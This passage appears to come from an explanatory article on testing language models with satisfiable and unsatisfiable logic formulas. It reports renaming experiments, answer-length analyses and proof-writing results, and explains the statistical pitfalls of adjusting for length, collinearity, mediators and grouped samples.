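Pairing each formula with a satisfiable twin would help separate these explanations. Negating one literal in each clause of a single vertex changes that vertex's label and makes the formula satisfiable, without changing the graph or the formula's length. A model that answers UNSAT because of how the graph looks would get the twin wrong.

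Abstentions add to the uncertainty. Mistral Large 3 gave no readable verdict for 29.2% of the formulas, including 58% of the random SAT ones, which leaves about 36 abstentions among its UNSAT formulas. Its 17-point gap amounts to only ten formulas, so abstaining at different rates on expanders and ladders could account for the whole gap. Verma excluded a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, because it abstained on 189 of the 243 formulas. Including it changes the pooled difference only to +2.5 points.

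### Renaming the pigeons

Llama 3.3 got a perfect score on the pigeonhole formulas even though they are among the hardest formulas for resolution. They are also a textbook example that people usually write in the same order. Verma therefore took five of them, with 3 to 7 holes, and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. These changes don't affect the length of a formula's shortest resolution proof.

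Llama 3.3 answered all five original formulas correctly but only 5 of the 75 altered versions. Its accuracy fell by 87 to 100 percentage points per formula, and by 93 on average. It therefore had no general way to recognise that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes. It may have recognised the familiar layout, but if it had relied on layout alone, it should also have answered UNSAT on satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole ones. It did so for only 18.8% of them, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density.

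Llama 4's accuracy changed only on the smallest formula, where it got 5 of the 15 altered versions right. This stability is not evidence that it is robust to renaming, because it got all five originals wrong and its accuracy could not have fallen.

### Does a model write more when the proof is harder?

A model might work longer on formulas that need longer proofs, even if its verdicts are poor. Verma compared answer lengths in tokens and found no sign of this in the three models above. Llama 3.3's median was 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, Llama 4 wrote less on expanders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference.

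These models write short answers, so a reasoning model is a better test. Only NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gave enough usable answers; a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 abstained on 72.8% of the formulas. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Nemotron used a median of 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the opposite of what proof difficulty predicts. With a limit of 32,768 and a new set of larger formulas, the order reversed (19,976 on expanders and 17,889 on ladders), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

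Nemotron took longest on the random UNSAT formulas, which are the easiest UNSAT formulas for Glucose. At the lower token limit, all 28 of its answers that contained a verdict had reached it, and almost all the verdicts were wrong. The full lengths of these answers are unknown, so Verma left them out of the correlations. The results don't show that Nemotron used its tokens badly, because nobody measured how much extra tokens would have helped on each formula.

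### When the model has to write the proof

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. It had 24 models write proofs, rather than only give verdicts, for eight families of logic problems, and a program checked each proof step by step. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 72% of its proofs correct after automatic repair of small syntax errors, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 53%.

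The strongest models did very well on problems that mostly need long chains of if-then steps. They did much worse on Tseitin formulas, a variant of the pigeonhole formulas, and *subset-cardinality* problems. A subset-cardinality problem takes a graph with left and right vertices and requires selecting at least half the edges at each left vertex and at most half at each right vertex, which the edge counts make impossible. No model reached 40% on these problems. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since some of the easier families had larger problems. The proofs weren't impossibly long either, because the researchers kept only problems for which an automatic prover had found a proof of fewer than 300 steps.

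So families that are hard for resolution in theory were also hard for models much stronger than Verma's. The two findings are compatible because a model asked for a verdict can use the parity argument directly, or guess, while a model asked for a proof in this format must build the contradiction from small steps that each use at most five earlier formulas, which makes the task resemble resolution. The families also differ in many visible ways, whereas Verma changed little besides the graph. The decisive experiment would be to ask strong models for checkable proofs on expanders and ladders of equal size.

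### Adjusting for length afterwards

An evaluator who already has the answers may try to separate length from difficulty by calculation. The simplest way is *stratifying*, which means comparing hard and easy formulas only within groups of similar length. In this invented example, the hard formulas are mostly long:

| | Easy formulas | Accuracy | Hard formulas | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 90% | 20 | 80% |
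| Long | 20 | 50% | 80 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 82% | 100 | 48% |

The overall gap is 34 points, but at either length it is only 10. The other 24 points arise because more of the hard formulas are long.

*Matching* pairs each hard formula with an easy one of the same length and discards those without a partner. The example would keep 20 pairs of short formulas and 20 pairs of long ones, and lose 60% of the data. *Regression* keeps everything by assuming a shape for the relationship, for instance

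log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · (clauses) + c · log(1 + conflicts)

where c measures the effect of difficulty at a fixed length. If the real effect of length is not a straight line on this scale, and accuracy falls off a cliff at some size, part of the effect of length can end up in c.

Nemotron's results show why this kind of adjustment is needed. On the expander formulas, its token use correlated with solver conflicts at 0.33, but the correlation fell to −0.01 after Verma controlled for the number of clauses. Within each size, the correlation was 0.48 at 12 variables, −0.01 at 18 and 0.04 at 24, and the 0.48 is no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. The original correlation apparently arose because larger formulas have more conflicts and get longer answers.

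### When the two can't be separated

On the ladder formulas, two of the non-reasoning models had strong correlations between tokens and conflicts, −0.58 and −0.61. Taken at face value, they wrote less when the solver had more trouble. But the ladder formulas have exactly the same ranking by conflicts as by number of clauses, so the same figures also describe the relationship between tokens and length. The formula for a correlation between tokens T and conflicts C that controls for length L is

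r(TC·L) = (r(TC) − r(TL) · r(CL)) / √((1 − r(TL)²)(1 − r(CL)²))

When conflicts and length rank the formulas identically, r(CL) is 1 and r(TC) equals r(TL). The numerator and denominator are then both zero, so the result is undefined. This differs from a result of zero, which would mean that difficulty has no effect beyond length. Software may still print a meaningless number because of rounding errors.

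This is *collinearity*, and it causes problems well before the correlation reaches 1. In a linear regression with two predictors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. At r = 0.95, the standard error is 3.2 times as large. An evaluator can easily report that difficulty has "no significant effect" after controlling for length when the data could not have revealed one. Adding more formulas of the same kind reduces the standard error only slowly, and at r = 1 it doesn't help at all. The evaluator needs formulas that differ in difficulty at the same length.

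### Controlling for too much

Even with good data, holding length fixed may remove part of the difficulty that the evaluator wants to measure. Within one family, a formula's difficulty comes mostly from its size. Urquhart's theorem is about how proofs grow as expanders grow, and a comparison at a single size leaves out that growth. Controlling for prompt length makes sense when testing whether an expander is harder than a ladder of the same size. It makes less sense when testing how adding variables affects a model, because lengthening the prompt is one of the ways that added variables affect it.

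Controlling for the length of the model's answer is riskier, because length is a *mediator*, a variable through which difficulty affects accuracy. Suppose that hard formulas lower accuracy by 20 points in total and make answers 4,000 tokens longer, and that each extra 1,000 tokens lowers accuracy by 4 points through accumulated slips. A regression that holds answer length fixed would then report an effect of only 4 points, because the other 16 act through length. *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises leaving mediators out when estimating the total effect, and *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment almost always a bad idea.

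The remaining 4 points may not be trustworthy either. When the answer to a hard formula is short, the model has often stopped early or reached the answer by chance, and when the answer to an easy formula is long, it has often lost track of its reasoning. Comparing answers of equal length compares these unusual cases with each other.

### How many formulas are there?

All these calculations also depend on counting independent observations correctly. Llama 3.3 failed on 70 of 75 altered pigeonhole formulas, but the 75 versions come from only five formulas. With the formula as the unit, the result is five declines out of five. If renaming had no effect and each formula were equally likely to go up or down, all five would move in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. Verma reports this figure, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 despite an average drop of 93 points.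 The drop is far too large to dismiss as noise for these five formulas, but it is uncertain how far the result applies to others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while accounting for the grouping gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. If every formula has k versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, then N answers are equivalent to about N/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With k = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the 75 pigeonhole versions are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

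The ladder formulas have a less obvious version of this problem. There is only one ladder of each size, so the 60 formulas differ only in size and in their labels. Negating an edge's variable throughout a formula changes the labels at both ends of that edge, and doing this along a path can move a label from any vertex to any other. All odd labellings of one ladder therefore give the same formula, apart from which variables are negated. This means the 60 ladder formulas are three formulas with about 20 patterns of negated variables each. The p-values in the results table are calculated as if they were 60 separate observations, so they probably overstate how much is known about ladders in general. The pooled figure also counts each formula three times, once per model, and Verma presents it only as a description.

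Several methods account for such groups. The simplest is to average the results across versions of each formula first, as Es-sebbani and colleagues did. The software library *evalci* (2026) estimates how much the score varies by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups instead of single answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a regression in which each group has its own baseline. None of these methods helps much with only three or five groups, because the variation between groups is then almost unknown.

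Extra versions of a formula make the estimate for that formula more precise, but they can't reduce the uncertainty from sampling few formulas. With 80 prompts, testing 40 formulas in two versions each would usually reveal more about sensitivity to renaming than testing five formulas in 16 versions each. Pigeonhole formulas with one more pigeon than holes come in only one form per size, so most of the 40 would have to come from other families, such as Tseitin formulas on many different graphs.
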